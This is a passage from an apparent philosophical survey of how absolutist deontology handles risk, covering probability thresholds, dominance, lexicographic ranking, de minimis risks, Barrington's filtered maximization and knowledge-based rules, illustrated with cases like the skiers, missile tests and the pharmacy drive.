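| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Chance that an innocent person dies | Expected innocent deaths |
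|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the brother | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb the building | 10% | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy a random city | 10% | 100% | 1,000,000 |

Almost everyone would rank the first tactic as the least objectionable and the third as by far the worst. But only the first exposes anyone to a risk above 10%, so the person-by-person threshold forbids it absolutely and allows the other two if the benefits are large enough. If Joe's only options are to shoot the brother or destroy a city, the threshold requires him to destroy a city, even though the expected number of innocent deaths is about ten million times higher. Lowering the threshold to 1% would not solve this problem, because the computer could choose among a hundred cities.

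The problem also appears when the expected harm stays the same. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) describes two commanders who each want to test a new missile. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning and hitting a building. Boris's would hit a building with 100 civilians inside. Doris's would be equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians inside or one with 101. The threshold is 0.3%.

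Barrington uses this example against theories that ignore any possibility below a threshold, but it applies equally well here. Each civilian near Boris bears a 0.4% risk, so Boris may not test his missile. The 200 civilians near Doris bear a 0.2% risk each, so she may test hers, although the expected number of deaths is 0.4 in both cases. Spreading the risk over more people may be fairer, which could be a reason to prefer Doris's test, but it hardly explains why no benefit could justify Boris's. If there were 400 buildings with 100 people in each, a missile certain to hit one of them would expose each person to a risk of only 0.25%, so Doris could fire it for a sufficiently good cause, knowing that it would kill a hundred civilians.

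A defender might reply that Joe's third tactic is quite unlike shooting the skiers. The shooter is unsure whether the men she will kill are innocent, whereas Joe knows that everyone in the ten cities is innocent and is unsure only which of them he will kill. Perhaps the threshold should apply only to doubts about innocence, with a separate prohibition on killing people known to be innocent. But then the threshold would no longer explain why someone may drive to the airport, since the pedestrian she might hit is certainly innocent too.

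The reply also leaves a version of the objection unanswered. In the seventh step of Tarsney's series of cases, an agent can save ten thousand people by killing a thousand, exactly ten of whom are innocent, but she doesn't know which ten. Each of the thousand has a 1% chance of being innocent, so with a threshold of 5% she may kill them all. If she then learns who the ten are, the probability for each of them rises to 100%, and she has to stop. On the person-by-person view, then, every step except the last is acceptable. Tarsney finds this very implausible, because it lets the agent kill innocent people as long as she takes care not to find out who they are.

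This criticism may be a little too harsh. If a judge learned which of a thousand convicts were innocent, she would have to release them, and nobody thinks this shows that it was wrong to sentence them on strong evidence. But a good judge would be eager to see a list of their names, whereas the agent in Tarsney's case has a reason not to open the list, since reading it would prevent her from saving ten thousand people. A defender of the threshold could add a duty to look at easily available evidence, but that wouldn't help when no list exists and the agent still knows that ten of her victims will be innocent.

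As for arbitrariness, the appeal to individual rights explains why the risk to each person matters more than the total, but not why a person's objection should become decisive at 5% rather than 4%. Tenenbaum observes that thresholds could vary with the seriousness of the duty, which he finds much more plausible than a single threshold for all duties. A person might well be entitled to object to a 1% risk of death but not to a 1% risk of a bruise. This gives a reason for one threshold to be lower than another, but it does not determine the value of any threshold or explain why the line should be sharp.

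### Deriving a threshold from dominance

Tarsney tries to derive the threshold from a principle of rational choice. He uses "choiceworthiness" to mean the strength of an agent's reasons, moral and otherwise, for choosing an option. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of choiceworthiness, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to.

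He illustrates this with two tickets on a fair coin toss. The heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails. Each pays nothing otherwise.

| | Chance of at least $0 | Chance of at least $1 | Chance of at least $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Tails ticket | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The heads ticket wins if the coin lands heads, so the tails ticket is not better in every case. But the tails ticket stochastically dominates the heads ticket. For any sum, it gives at least as good a chance of winning that much, so there seems to be no good reason to choose the heads ticket.

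This principle is useful to absolutists because it requires only a ranking of outcomes. They can therefore avoid multiplying infinity by a probability, which made every medication come out equally bad.

Tarsney applies it to the man who has a ticket for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. If he made no promise, going to the game has a choiceworthiness of +20 and painting has +5. If he did promise, an absolutist ranks keeping the promise above both of these and breaking it below both. Tarsney represents keeping it as plus infinity and breaking it as minus infinity. Suppose the chance that he promised is exactly one half.

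| | At least as good as breaking a promise | At least +5 | At least +20 | As good as keeping a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the house | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Go to the game | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Painting is at least as likely to reach every level, and more likely to reach two of them, so he ought to paint. If the chance of a promise falls to 49%, painting no longer dominates, because it has only a 49% chance of reaching +20 and the game has a 51% chance. More generally, if *p* is the probability of a promise, painting reaches +20 or better with probability *p* and the game with probability 1 − *p*, so painting dominates when *p* is at least one half.

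The exact values don't matter as long as the ranking stays the same. A moderate deontologist who assigned +9,001 to keeping the promise and −9,001 to breaking it would get the same threshold. Tarsney also notes a precedent in probabiliorism, a view held by some Catholic moral theologians, on which a morally risky act is permissible only if it is less than 50% likely to be wrong.

The threshold changes if the man is unsure how much he would enjoy himself. Suppose his team has a one-in-three chance of losing, which would make the game worth −10. The game now reaches +20 with probability ⅔(1 − *p*), and painting dominates once *p* is at least 40%.

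The argument requires an absolutist to rank keeping a promise very high, as well as ranking breaking one very low. If keeping it were no better than an ordinary afternoon of painting, painting could never reach +20. The game would have some chance of reaching +20 unless the promise were certain, so painting would not dominate the game at any lower probability. The same assumption sounds slightly odd for killing, since not killing anyone doesn't seem like a great achievement. Tarsney could answer that choiceworthiness measures how strong the reasons for an act are, and the reasons against killing are very strong.

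This answers the charge of arbitrariness much better than the person-by-person view can. The threshold is one half because the risky option stops having any advantage over the safe one at that point, not because one half feels right. This also explains why the line is sharp, since the game still offers a better chance of a good afternoon at 49% but not at 50%.

The simple argument gives a threshold that is far too high for serious constraints. Tarsney accepts that a judge should not ignore the constraint against punishing the innocent just because the defendant is 49% likely to be innocent. The argument also gives the same threshold for killing as for white lies. One of his replies is that, below the threshold, an absolutist can fall back on weighing consequences, so her decisions will be no worse than a consequentialist's. This reply won't satisfy anyone who became a deontologist because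 a consequentialist's decisions seemed unacceptable.

Tarsney's better reply is that dominance sets only a minimum requirement, and deontologists may add stricter ones. But those would need a separate justification, and if the judge's limit ought to be 5%, deontologists would still have to explain why it should be 5%. Tarsney's own tentative view is that avoiding dominated options is the *only* requirement of rational choice under uncertainty, which leaves him little room to add anything stricter. He reports, however, that the threshold can be much closer to zero when an agent is also very uncertain about other things that affect how choiceworthy her options are. Under those conditions, it is also lower for more serious violations and higher when the safe option requires giving up more.

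### Judging each choice separately

A threshold of one half still faces the accumulation problem. If each of two skiers has a 40% chance of being innocent, the risk of each shot is below the threshold, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Tarsney responds with a principle he calls Minimalism, on which the riskiness of the options determines what an agent may do in a single choice, but the combined riskiness of acts from different choices doesn't matter morally. If such a combination is permissible or forbidden at all, that follows from the status of the individual acts. The shooter may therefore kill the first skier and may kill the second, so she may kill both.

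He argues that deontologists have a reason to accept this that is independent of the skiers. They think it wrong to tell a lie now even if it is the only way to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. Since they refuse to trade violations in one choice against violations in another, it makes sense that they would also refuse to add up the risks of violations across choices.

Tarsney handles the single-bullet case by distinguishing choices from bodily movements. He imagines a machine with four buttons. The red one sends a friend a white lie about his haircut, the green one steals $1,000 from a large corporation and gives it to charity, the yellow one does both, and the blue one does neither. Someone who presses yellow makes two choices with one movement. Similarly, a shooter who could kill either skier alone makes two choices even if she kills both with one bullet. Tarsney roughly counts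 choices by how many things the agent can control independently. He admits that he has no worked-out account of this, and that the lack of one may prove fatal.

Even if the test works, it doesn't help a shooter who can only kill both skiers or neither. She faces one choice with a 64% risk, so she may not fire, though she would have been allowed to kill the same two men if she had also been able to spare one of them. Tarsney calls this result extremely counterintuitive and his solution imperfect, but thinks that an absolutist has to accept something at least as strange somewhere. The person-by-person threshold avoids this result, because each skier's risk is the same whether or not the shooter could have spared the other. But it handles Joe's tactics much worse than Tarsney's view does. On Tarsney's view, Joe may not destroy a random city, because that is a single choice that is certain to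 kill innocent people. The 10.1% chance that the leader's brother is innocent is well below one half.

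## Putting duties first and ignoring very small risks

Most of the thresholds considered so far apply to each act on its own, so an act is either too risky or it isn't. An absolutist could instead compare acts and require whichever does least to violate her duties. The lexicographic model does this by giving every outcome two numbers, one for how badly the agent violates her duties and one for everything else of value. She chooses the act with the better expected value on the first number and considers the second only if the acts tie. The name comes from dictionaries, which use the second letter to order words only when the first letters match.

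### Duties first, everything else as a tie-breaker

Martin Smith applies the model to his example of the doctor with three medications and to the example of the friend who wants painkillers from the pharmacy. A death scores (−1, 0) and a headache scores (0, −1).

| Option | First number (deaths) | Second number (headaches) |
|---|---|---|
| Medication with a 20% chance of killing the patient | −0.2 | 0 |
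| Medication with a 1% chance | −0.01 | 0 |
| Medication with a 0.000001% chance | −0.00000001 | 0 |
| Drive to the pharmacy | −0.00000001 | 0 |
| Stay at home and let the friend suffer | 0 | −1 |

The three medications are now ranked in the right order, which they were not when a death was infinitely bad. Deaths also still have lexical priority over headaches, since a million headaches score (0, −1,000,000), which ranks above one certain death.

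But the friend gets no painkillers, because driving scores very slightly below zero on the first number and staying at home scores exactly zero. The headache is never considered, and even a million headaches would make no difference. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2023), in *Absolutism and its Limits*, call it untenable that no amount of minor benefit could outweigh any risk to a life. Two acts almost never have exactly the same chance of killing someone, so an agent who followed the model would spend her life minimising that chance. Shelly Kagan, whom Barrington quotes, described such a person as "huddled in the corner, not daring to move".

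Smith's first number counts deaths, but a constraint against killing would have to count only killings. The model would then give the wrong verdict in the doctor's case too. If she gives no medication, the patient dies of the disease and she has killed no one. The model would therefore require her to let him die to avoid a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing him.

The model has this result because it gives up continuity, an assumption of standard expected utility theory. Relief is better than a headache, and a headache is better than death. Continuity implies that, for some small chance of death, a gamble between relief and death is exactly as good as the headache. On the lexicographic model there is no such gamble, because any chance of death makes the gamble worse than the headache.

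### Leaving out negligible risks

Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2017) keeps the two-level ranking but adds a rule about which possibilities to consider. He imagines an official who must decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Passengers would enjoy the faster rides, but pedestrians might misjudge the speed of the quiet cars and step in front of them. The official believes that no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a death, so the first number measures safety and the second measures satisfaction. The figures are illustrative.

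| Option | If pedestrians are careless | If pedestrians are careful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | (−1,000, 1), chance 0.1% | (0, 1), chance 99.9% | (−1, 1) |
| Keep the limit | (−2, −1), chance 45% | (0, −1), chance 55% | (−0.9, −1) |

Keeping the limit scores −0.9 for safety and raising it scores −1, so the model requires her to keep it. Lee-Stronach thinks she should instead leave out de minimis risks, which are small enough that an agent may disregard them. She compares the probability of each possibility with that of the most probable alternative, and drops it if the odds are lower than some cut-off, such as 1 to 99. She then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one and applies the two-level ranking. If she raises the limit, the odds of careless pedestrians are 1 to 999, so she drops that possibility. Raising the limit now scores (0, 1), which beats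 the (−0.9, −1) for keeping it.

Critics can object that any cut-off is arbitrary. Lee-Stronach answers that the right cut-off is the one that would lead to the best results, on the two-level ranking, if the official followed it as a rule. An official who investigated every conspiracy theory about public safety would make slow decisions, and probably bad ones. How much she should ignore depends on the stakes, the quality of her information, the time she has and how well she weighs evidence.

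This gives a cut-off a purpose, which the thresholds of 5% or 10% in earlier examples lacked. But it justifies ignoring small risks only as a way of coping with limited time and ability. Lee-Stronach concedes in his doctoral thesis that the original problem might return for agents who could handle tiny probabilities. The justification also doesn't seem to apply to the ordinary driver. She already knows she might kill a pedestrian, and she can take this into account without effort. She thinks the risk is too small to keep her at home, not that it is too much trouble to consider.

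Smith argues that even an ideal agent may need to ignore small risks, because if she treated every drive as a matter of life and death, she would lose sight of the value of curing a headache. That is a good reason to want to revise the view, but it doesn't explain why a risk stops mattering below a certain size. His version makes two changes. It permits agents to ignore de minimis risks without requiring them to, and it keeps the ignored outcomes in the description of the problem, discounting them only when the agent ranks her options. She can therefore count an outcome again if new evidence makes it more likely, whereas an official who had deleted careless pedestrians from her model would have no probability to update.

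The accumulation problem also returns. Suppose there is a 0.7% chance that pedestrians will be careless on weekdays and a 0.7% chance that they will be careless at weekends, and the official ignores anything below about 1%. She can ignore each possibility, but the chance of one or the other may be 1.4%, which she can't ignore. Lee-Stronach replies that the official must first settle what she cares about. If children are in particular danger at weekends, she may need to treat the two periods separately so that no group bears an unfair share of the risk. With a risk such as a nuclear disaster, which threatens everyone equally, she may care only about the total probability. Settling on one description removes the contradiction, but her decision can then depend on how she divides up the possibilities.

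### Which kinds of absolutism can handle risk

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach asks the more general question of which absolutist theories could give acceptable advice about risk. He distinguishes three kinds of theory, which can overlap:

- Option absolutism is the kind that Jackson and Smith attacked. It looks only at the act itself, including its possible outcomes and their probabilities.
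- Relational absolutism also looks at what else the agent could do.
- Property absolutism looks at a privileged set of features, such as whether the act respects other people's rights, and lets no other feature make up for a failure in these.

An adequate theory has to meet several conditions. It must give a consistent verdict on every act. It must allow some acts that might violate a constraint, and absolutely forbid some acts that are not certain to violate one. It must treat morally equivalent acts alike. And if an agent has to choose between two acts that do equal good, the theory must allow only the less wrongful one. The paper then proves four results.

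1. Because of the accumulation problem, option absolutism cannot allow some risks, forbid others and still treat equivalent acts alike. The proof assumes that each feature of an act makes the same moral difference whatever else is true of the act. Lee-Stronach calls this separability, and notes that Lazar and Tenenbaum have defended views that deny it.

2. Even without the condition about equivalent acts, option absolutism fails the one about less wrongful acts. Suppose someone has to play Russian roulette on an unwilling victim, with either five bullets in the six chambers or six. Both acts exceed any sensible limit, so the theory forbids both, when she plainly ought to use five. (Lee-Stronach adds that using five would still be wrongful, and could still be grounds for shame or punishment.)

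3. A relational absolutist who maximises expected moral value and accepts separability cannot maintain a constraint. If every extra benefit counts for as much as the one before, enough benefits will outweigh any finite wrong.

4. Some forms of property absolutism meet all the conditions. The two-level ranking is one. Another puts a ceiling on how much benefits can count when they compete with duties.

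Jackson and Smith were therefore right about the theories they defined as absolutist, but their argument doesn't refute every theory that forbids trading rights for benefits. The success of the two-level ranking is limited, though, because Lee-Stronach requires only that *some* risky acts be permissible. The ranking meets this requirement by letting the doctor use the safest of three slightly dangerous medications. A theory could satisfy all his conditions and still forbid ordinary activities such as driving to the pharmacy.

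Lee-Stronach also offers a moral rationale for the successful rules. He suggests that the value of doing good depends on not having done wrong. If a society secures its happiness by torturing an innocent child, that happiness does little or nothing to justify the torture, however many people share it. The dependence runs only one way, because respecting the child is worthwhile even if it makes no one happier. He finds a precedent in Kant, who held that a good will is the condition of every other good, including happiness. On the two-level ranking, the value of benefits depends entirely on the agent's respecting others, whereas with a ceiling on benefits, wrongdoing cancels only part of that value.

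This is an attractive explanation of why relieving a million headaches cannot justify killing someone for certain, but it is less clear that it explains what the two-level ranking implies about risk. If the driver reaches the pharmacy without killing anyone, nothing has cancelled the value of the painkillers. Before she leaves, this outcome is 99.999999% likely. The idea that wrongdoing cancels benefits therefore seems to support discounting the painkillers by one part in a hundred million, not ignoring them completely. Lee-Stronach's thesis lists as an open question how to weigh benefits when we are uncertain whether something has cancelled them.

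### Barrington's objections to ignoring small risks

The two-level ranking therefore still needs a way to permit small risks. Barrington argues that ignoring them is the wrong way, and he illustrates the first problem with two missile commanders. Suppose each commander ignores any possibility with a probability below 0.3%. Boris has to count his 0.4% chance of killing 100 people, so he may not test his missile. Doris's 0.4% chance is split between two buildings, at 0.2% each, so she ignores both possibilities and may test her missile as if it were perfectly safe.

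Doris's test is no safer than Boris's, and the verdicts differ only because of the number of ways each test could go wrong. The agent could ignore a risk of any size if it were divided finely enough. For example, an act that was 90% likely to kill someone could do so in 400 different ways, each with a probability of 0.225%, and the agent would ignore them all.

One could lower the cut-off for commanders who face more possibilities. Barrington replies with a third commander, Morris, who may test his missile because its chance of an accident is slightly less than 0.3%. Now suppose that a successful test also wins Morris one of 400 different prizes. Each way of succeeding then has a probability of about 0.25%, so at the original cut-off he has to ignore success as well as failure. If he lowers the cut-off far enough to count the prizes, he also has to count the accident, so adding a prize makes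 a permissible test impermissible.

Lee-Stronach's odds-based rule has a similar difficulty. Suppose the official thinks there is a 0.8% chance that pedestrians will be careless if she raises the speed limit. The odds of careless pedestrians against careful ones are 1 to 124, so she ignores the risk. If she then divides the remaining 99.2% equally between careful pedestrians in wet weather and careful pedestrians in dry weather, the odds against the most probable alternative become 1 to 62. She now has to count the risk and keep the old limit, only because she distinguished wet weather from dry. Smith recognises that problems of this kind could defeat the whole framework. To solve them, he defines negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable it is.

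A simpler solution would be to add up the risks of every way an act might violate a duty and apply the cut-off to the total. Boris and Doris would then get the same answer. But ignoring small totals still causes trouble, as Barrington's next case shows. In it, a doctor may ignore any risk of killing a patient below one in 500,000. An ordinary dose of a vaccine has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of being fatal. While waiting for her patient, she mixes a chemical into a dose that turns it bright pink and makes it a hundred times more dangerous. The pink dose's risk of one in a million is still below the cut-off, so she ignores it too and may inject either dose.

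She could use the ignored risks to break ties. But if the pink dose cost a penny less, there would be no tie, and she would have to choose it. She could instead move the cut-off to one in fifty million, so that she counted the risk from the pink dose and ignored the risk from the ordinary one. Suppose a blue vaccine then arrives with a risk of only one in a billion. To prefer it, she has to lower the cut-off again, and now she counts the risk from the ordinary vaccine. Giving the ordinary vaccine was better than giving none before the blue one arrived and is worse afterwards, although neither option has changed.

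An agent who ignores a possibility also ignores how bad it would be. Barrington compares an ordinary car with one wired to the world's nuclear weapons, so that hitting a pedestrian would launch them and destroy all life on Earth. The chance of hitting someone is the same in both cars. If it is small enough to ignore in the ordinary car, it is small enough to ignore in the nuclear one, and the driver has no reason to prefer either. Similarly, the repaired model in the speed-limit example would still favour the higher limit if careless pedestrians meant a million deaths instead of a thousand.

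Lee-Stronach can say that the cut-off should be lower when more is at stake. That works if the nuclear car is the only one available. But if the driver could also take the ordinary car, a cut-off low enough to rule out the nuclear car also makes her count the ordinary car's risk, and under the two-level ranking she must then stay at home.

She could use a different cut-off for each option. Barrington replies with the case of a man who has promised not to play the trumpet when his housemate is home. The housemate sleeps at home one randomly chosen night a year, so the chance that he is there tonight is 1 in 365, just small enough to ignore. A rich friend offers the man a bet that pays $1 billion if the housemate is home and costs a cent if he isn't. The man obviously ought to accept, but if he ignores the chance of winning, he will think he is throwing away a cent. With separate cut-offs,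 he could count that chance when he considers the bet and ignore it when he considers the trumpet. But suppose that playing a gold trumpet commits him to the bet and playing a silver one does not. Gold is clearly better, but no cut-off for that option gives this answer. If he ignores the chance that his housemate is home, he will think gold costs him a cent for nothing. If he counts it, he must also count the chance of breaking his promise, and then he may not play gold at all.

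### Filtered maximization

Barrington concludes that an absolutist should exclude acts that are too risky, and should not exclude possibilities that are too improbable. His alternative, filtered maximization, has four steps:

1. Give each possible outcome a "duty value", which is lower the more seriously the agent violates her duties in it.
2. Calculate the expected duty value of each act by multiplying the duty value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results.
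3. Discard every act whose expected duty value is below a fixed minimum.
4. From the acts that remain, choose the one with the highest expected value overall, counting both the benefits and the badness of any violations.

Barrington illustrates this with Gary, who needs to get to work and has several cars. Killing someone has a duty value of −10 million, and the minimum is −1,000, so Gary may not take more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person. Suppose getting to work is worth 100 and the unsafe car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone.

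| Option | Chance of an accident | Deaths in an accident | Expected duty value | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe car | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | −10,000 | Discarded |
| Nuclear car | 1 in 1 million | 8 billion | −80 billion | Discarded |
| Safe car | 1 in 1 million | 1 | −10 | 90 |
| Self-driving car | 1 in 10 billion | 1 | −0.001 | 99.999 |

Under filtered maximization, Gary should take the self-driving car, or the safe car if the self-driving one isn't available. No benefit could justify taking the unsafe car. The nuclear car is no more likely to crash than the safe car, but he must discard it because a crash would be much worse. Boris and Doris get the same verdict, since each missile would kill 0.4 people on average. Filtered maximization also avoids the worst result of the person-by-person threshold, which required Joe to destroy a random city instead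 of shooting the enemy leader's brother. Any minimum that allowed Joe to destroy the city would also allow him to shoot the brother.

An absolutist who ranks some duties above others can repeat the filter. She first discards acts that do too badly by her highest duties, then those that do too badly by her highest and second-highest duties together, and so on. Duties of the same rank can be weighed against each other. If lying has a duty value of −100 and helping a murderer find his victim has a duty value of −100,000, then someone who would never lie merely for benefits could still lie to avoid a more than one-in-a-thousand chance of helping the murderer. This would have allowed Kant's householder to lie to protect his friend.

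The filter still requires a numerical minimum, and Barrington does not derive −1,000 from anything. The filter also applies to each act separately, so it has the problems that Lee-Stronach proved for option absolutism. If the minimum is equivalent to a 5% chance of killing one innocent person, the agent may again shoot either of the two skiers but may not kill both with one bullet. Someone forced to choose between five bullets and six would have to discard both options, and Barrington does not settle what that person should do then.

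*Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) recommends absolute constraints as a safety measure for AI systems. A simplified model from the paper handles the forced choice better. The agent rounds the expected violation of each act to the nearest multiple of some number, compares the rounded figures, and breaks ties by expected value. If she rounds to the nearest 0.01 killings, five bullets count as 0.83 and six count as 1, so she uses five. She could also choose an act with an 83.1% risk over one with an 83.0% risk in order to cure billions of headaches, because both risks round to 0.83. The two-level ranking would forbid this. To stop small risks from accumulating, Barrington suggests rounding more finely for someone who has already taken some. But that brings back the awkward consequence Tarsney noticed, that a person might have to refuse a rescue today because of risks she took years ago.

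### The price in decision theory

No assignment of probabilities and values can represent filtered maximization as maximizing expected value, so filtered maximization must break at least one of the axioms behind the standard theory. Barrington identifies the axiom as independence, which implies that an agent comparing two acts can ignore any circumstance in which they have the same result.

| | 94% chance | 4% chance | 2% chance |
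|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | Good result | Bad result | Killing |
| Act B | Good result | Killing | Killing |

Act A has a 2% chance of killing and passes the filter. Act B has a 6% chance and fails, so the agent must choose A. Both acts kill in the last column. If she removes that column and rescales the other probabilities, B has only about a 4.1% chance of killing and passes. She should then choose B if the bad result is bad enough. Barrington doesn't think this should trouble an absolutist, and he seems right. If there is a limit on the total risk an agent may take, a risk common to both acts counts toward it.

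A conflict with the principle of dominance is harder to accept. An agent points a revolver with 100 chambers at Amber, knowing that exactly one chamber is loaded. If it is the first chamber, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will lead to many other people's deaths. If it is any other chamber, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nobody else is in danger. If a 1% risk of killing passes the filter and enough lives are at stake, the agent ought to pull the trigger. Yet if she knew that the first chamber was loaded, she would have to refuse, because pulling the trigger would certainly kill Amber. If she knew that it wasn't loaded, she would have no reason to pull. She therefore ought to do something that she would have to reject if she knew whether the first chamber was loaded, whatever the answer, and this gives her a reason not to look.

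In defence, Barrington changes the case slightly, so that the other people are in danger only if chamber 67 is loaded. It then seems fine to take a 1% risk of killing Amber to avoid a 1% risk of many deaths. The probabilities are the same as before, so he doubts that an absolutist could have grounds for treating the two cases differently. He thinks the arguments on both sides are reasonably strong.

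Barrington finds a result about randomising the hardest to defend. Suppose that 99 of the 100 chambers are loaded and that many people will die if the one empty chamber is in position and the agent doesn't pull the trigger. She must not pull it, however many lives are at stake. But she could plan to toss fourteen coins and pull the trigger only if they all land heads. That plan has a 0.99 × 0.5¹⁴ chance of killing Amber, or about 1 in 16,500. On the figures in Gary's case, this passes the filter, so if enough lives are at stake she ought to toss the coins. If all fourteen land heads and she can still choose whether to fire, then under the filter she must not, because her chance of killing Amber is back to 99%. Barrington doubts that any absolutist can avoid this kind of result, because anyone can use coins to turn a large risk into a small one.

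## Knowledge or normality in place of probability

The thresholds, cut-offs and filters described so far all start from the probability that an act will break a constraint. Much of their trouble arises because small probabilities add up to large ones, and because anyone can split a large probability into small ones by describing the outcomes more finely. Some philosophers think deontologists should instead ask what the agent knows about her act, or how abnormal it would be for the act to cause harm.

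### Two rules about knowledge

Isaacs (2014), in *Duty and knowledge*, proposed that deontologists should pair the evidence-relative "ought" with knowledge-first epistemology. This approach, from Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), treats knowledge as a basic state of mind instead of analysing it as a kind of true belief. According to Tenenbaum, Isaacs makes the agent's knowledge part of the duties themselves. Lazar remarks in a footnote that even Isaacs does not endorse the proposal, so Isaacs apparently meant it more as an option for deontologists than as his own view.

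A deontologist might use knowledge in place of probability to avoid a problem raised by Jackson and Smith, who argued that absolutists must forbid every risk, forbid only certainties, or draw an unstable line at some probability in between. Knowledge also lies between the two extremes, but it isn't a level of probability. A man who fires at somebody's head from a yard away knows that he is about to kill, although his gun could jam. Someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery doesn't know before the draw that it will lose. She can learn from a newspaper that it lost, even if newspapers misprint results more often than once in a million times.

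There are two ways to turn this into a rule, and they are easy to confuse:

- The lenient rule forbids an act only if the agent knows that it breaks the constraint.
- The strict rule permits an act only if the agent knows that it does not break the constraint.

They agree whenever she knows the relevant facts. When she doesn't, the lenient rule lets her act and the strict rule stops her.

Suppose the shooter may kill murderous skiers but never innocent ones, and each of two skiers has a 4% chance of being innocent. Whether she knows that they are murderers depends on where the 4% comes from. If she has read each man's written plan to start an avalanche, and the 4% allows for forgery, she plausibly knows that both are murderers. If she knows only that 96 of every 100 skiers on the mountain are hired killers, her evidence seems too much like a lottery ticket holder's evidence that the ticket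 will lose to give her knowledge about either man.

Smith gives an example of a purer lottery. A friend has a headache, and the only painkillers are in a pile of ten million identical pills, ten of which are poisonous. A pill picked at random has a one-in-a-million chance of killing him.

| Situation | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| She has read both skiers' plans | May shoot both | May shoot both |
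| She has only the 96% statistic | May shoot both | May shoot neither |
| She knows that exactly one skier is innocent, but not which | May shoot either, but not both | May shoot neither |
| One-in-a-million pill | May hand it over | May not hand it over |

The third row shows that the lenient rule still has the accumulation problem. The shooter doesn't know that the first skier is innocent, and she doesn't know that the second is, but she knows that killing both would kill an innocent man. The rule is also far too weak. A poisoner whose dose has a 20% chance of failing doesn't know that it will kill, so the rule does not forbid her to serve it.

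The strict rule handles the skiers much better. If the shooter knows that each man is a murderer, and anyone who knows two things also knows them both together, then she may shoot both with one bullet or with two. She may not shoot a man she doesn't know to be a murderer. But the strict rule forbids handing over the pill, and would do so even if the pile held a trillion pills. It may forbid driving too. If one in a hundred million trips to the pharmacy kills somebody, a driver could reason that her own trip might be the fatal one and conclude that she doesn't know it is safe. The strict rule is tolerable only if Tenenbaum is right in thinking that people are nearly always in a position to know that they aren't killing anyone.

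Neither rule can compare risks when the agent lacks knowledge. One of the doctor's three medications is far safer than the others, but if fatal reactions occur at random, she doesn't know, for any of the three, whether it will kill her patient. The lenient rule therefore permits all three, and the strict rule forbids all three. Alex Jackson (not Frank Jackson) argues that knowledge cannot explain why it is rational to act on a partial belief, meaning one held with less than full confidence. He does not think this refutes the principle that people should act on what they know, because that principle covers only full belief. But the doctor has only partial beliefs about her medications and still has to choose one.

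### Risk as a change in the available acts

Tenenbaum agrees that knowledge suits deontology better than probability does, but he thinks duties shouldn't be stated in terms of knowledge. Suppose a host ought to serve vegetarian food to vegetarian guests. If the duty were to serve it to guests she *knows* to be vegetarian, a host who loved meat could escape the duty by not asking. Tenenbaum thinks the duty is just to serve vegetarian food to guests who are vegetarian. A host who isn't sure has to find out, and she can stop asking once she knows. This gives a simple answer to how much information people must gather before they act, a question Holly Smith had argued is very hard for deontologists to answer if they assign values to fulfilling and violating duties.

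Tenenbaum thinks knowledge matters because it affects what a person can do intentionally. If an officer orders a soldier to run at a six-minute-mile pace, the soldier may reasonably reply that he doesn't know whether he can. A sensible officer would then tell him to try, which is a different order. Similarly, a man who can't remember what he promised his wife might buy yogurt in the hope that it was yogurt. Tenenbaum denies that buying the yogurt counts as keeping the promise with, say, a 30% probability. As long as the man can't find out what he promised, he can't intentionally keep the promise. He can only do other things, such as buying yogurt to reduce the chance of disappointing her, and he may owe her an apology if he forgot through carelessness.

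This is the basis of Tenenbaum's case against what he calls the multiplicative model, on which the rightness of an act depends on multiplying the values of possibilities by their probabilities. He counts probability thresholds as a version of the model if they vary with the seriousness of the duty. The model makes sense for someone trying to produce as much of some value as possible. But a deontologist who thinks lying is wrong because it is disrespectful has no such aim, and it is unclear why a 30% chance of lying should amount to 30% of the disrespect. For her, uncertainty changes which acts are available, rather than just reducing the weight of the considerations that would apply under certainty.

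Tenenbaum accepts that probabilities matter. If it is wrong to drive a truck across a field because children might be playing there, it can't become permissible when the school holidays make children more likely. But he argues that a deontologist can accept this without multiplying probabilities by utilities. Suppose that shooting at an attacker is wrong because it would seriously endanger a bystander running towards the line of fire. Aiming a millimetre further away from her would make the shot very slightly less likely to hit her, and it seems that this could not make it permissible. Under standard expected utility theory, there must be cases in which it does, because the verdict changes at some exact probability.

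Tenenbaum suggests separate rules for different kinds of act instead of a scale. An absolutist might hold that nobody may kill, that nobody may endanger a life except to secure a very significant good, and that people may impose trivial risks for small goods. The last rule would permit the trip to the pharmacy even if the driver doesn't know it is safe, so Tenenbaum is not committed to the strict rule for every activity.

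Tenenbaum rejects the obvious objection that "endangering" is just a vague name for a range of probabilities. He says he is a below-average driver and a phenomenally bad shot, so a passenger in his car might be more likely to die than a man he fires at from ten metres away. Yet firing at the man endangers him in the relevant sense, and giving the passenger a lift doesn't. This is a good example, though it may show only that intentions and social customs matter as well as probabilities. Tenenbaum adds that even if probability did determine which kind an act belongs to, the kind could still be what matters morally.

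It is less clear that these categories help with the skiers. Tenenbaum considers a rule for self-defence that permits killing culpable aggressors and absolutely forbids all other killing. He says the permission applies only if the agent knows her target is a culpable aggressor, which brings back the strict rule. If all the evidence against a skier is statistical, the agent must let ten people die, however strong the statistics are.

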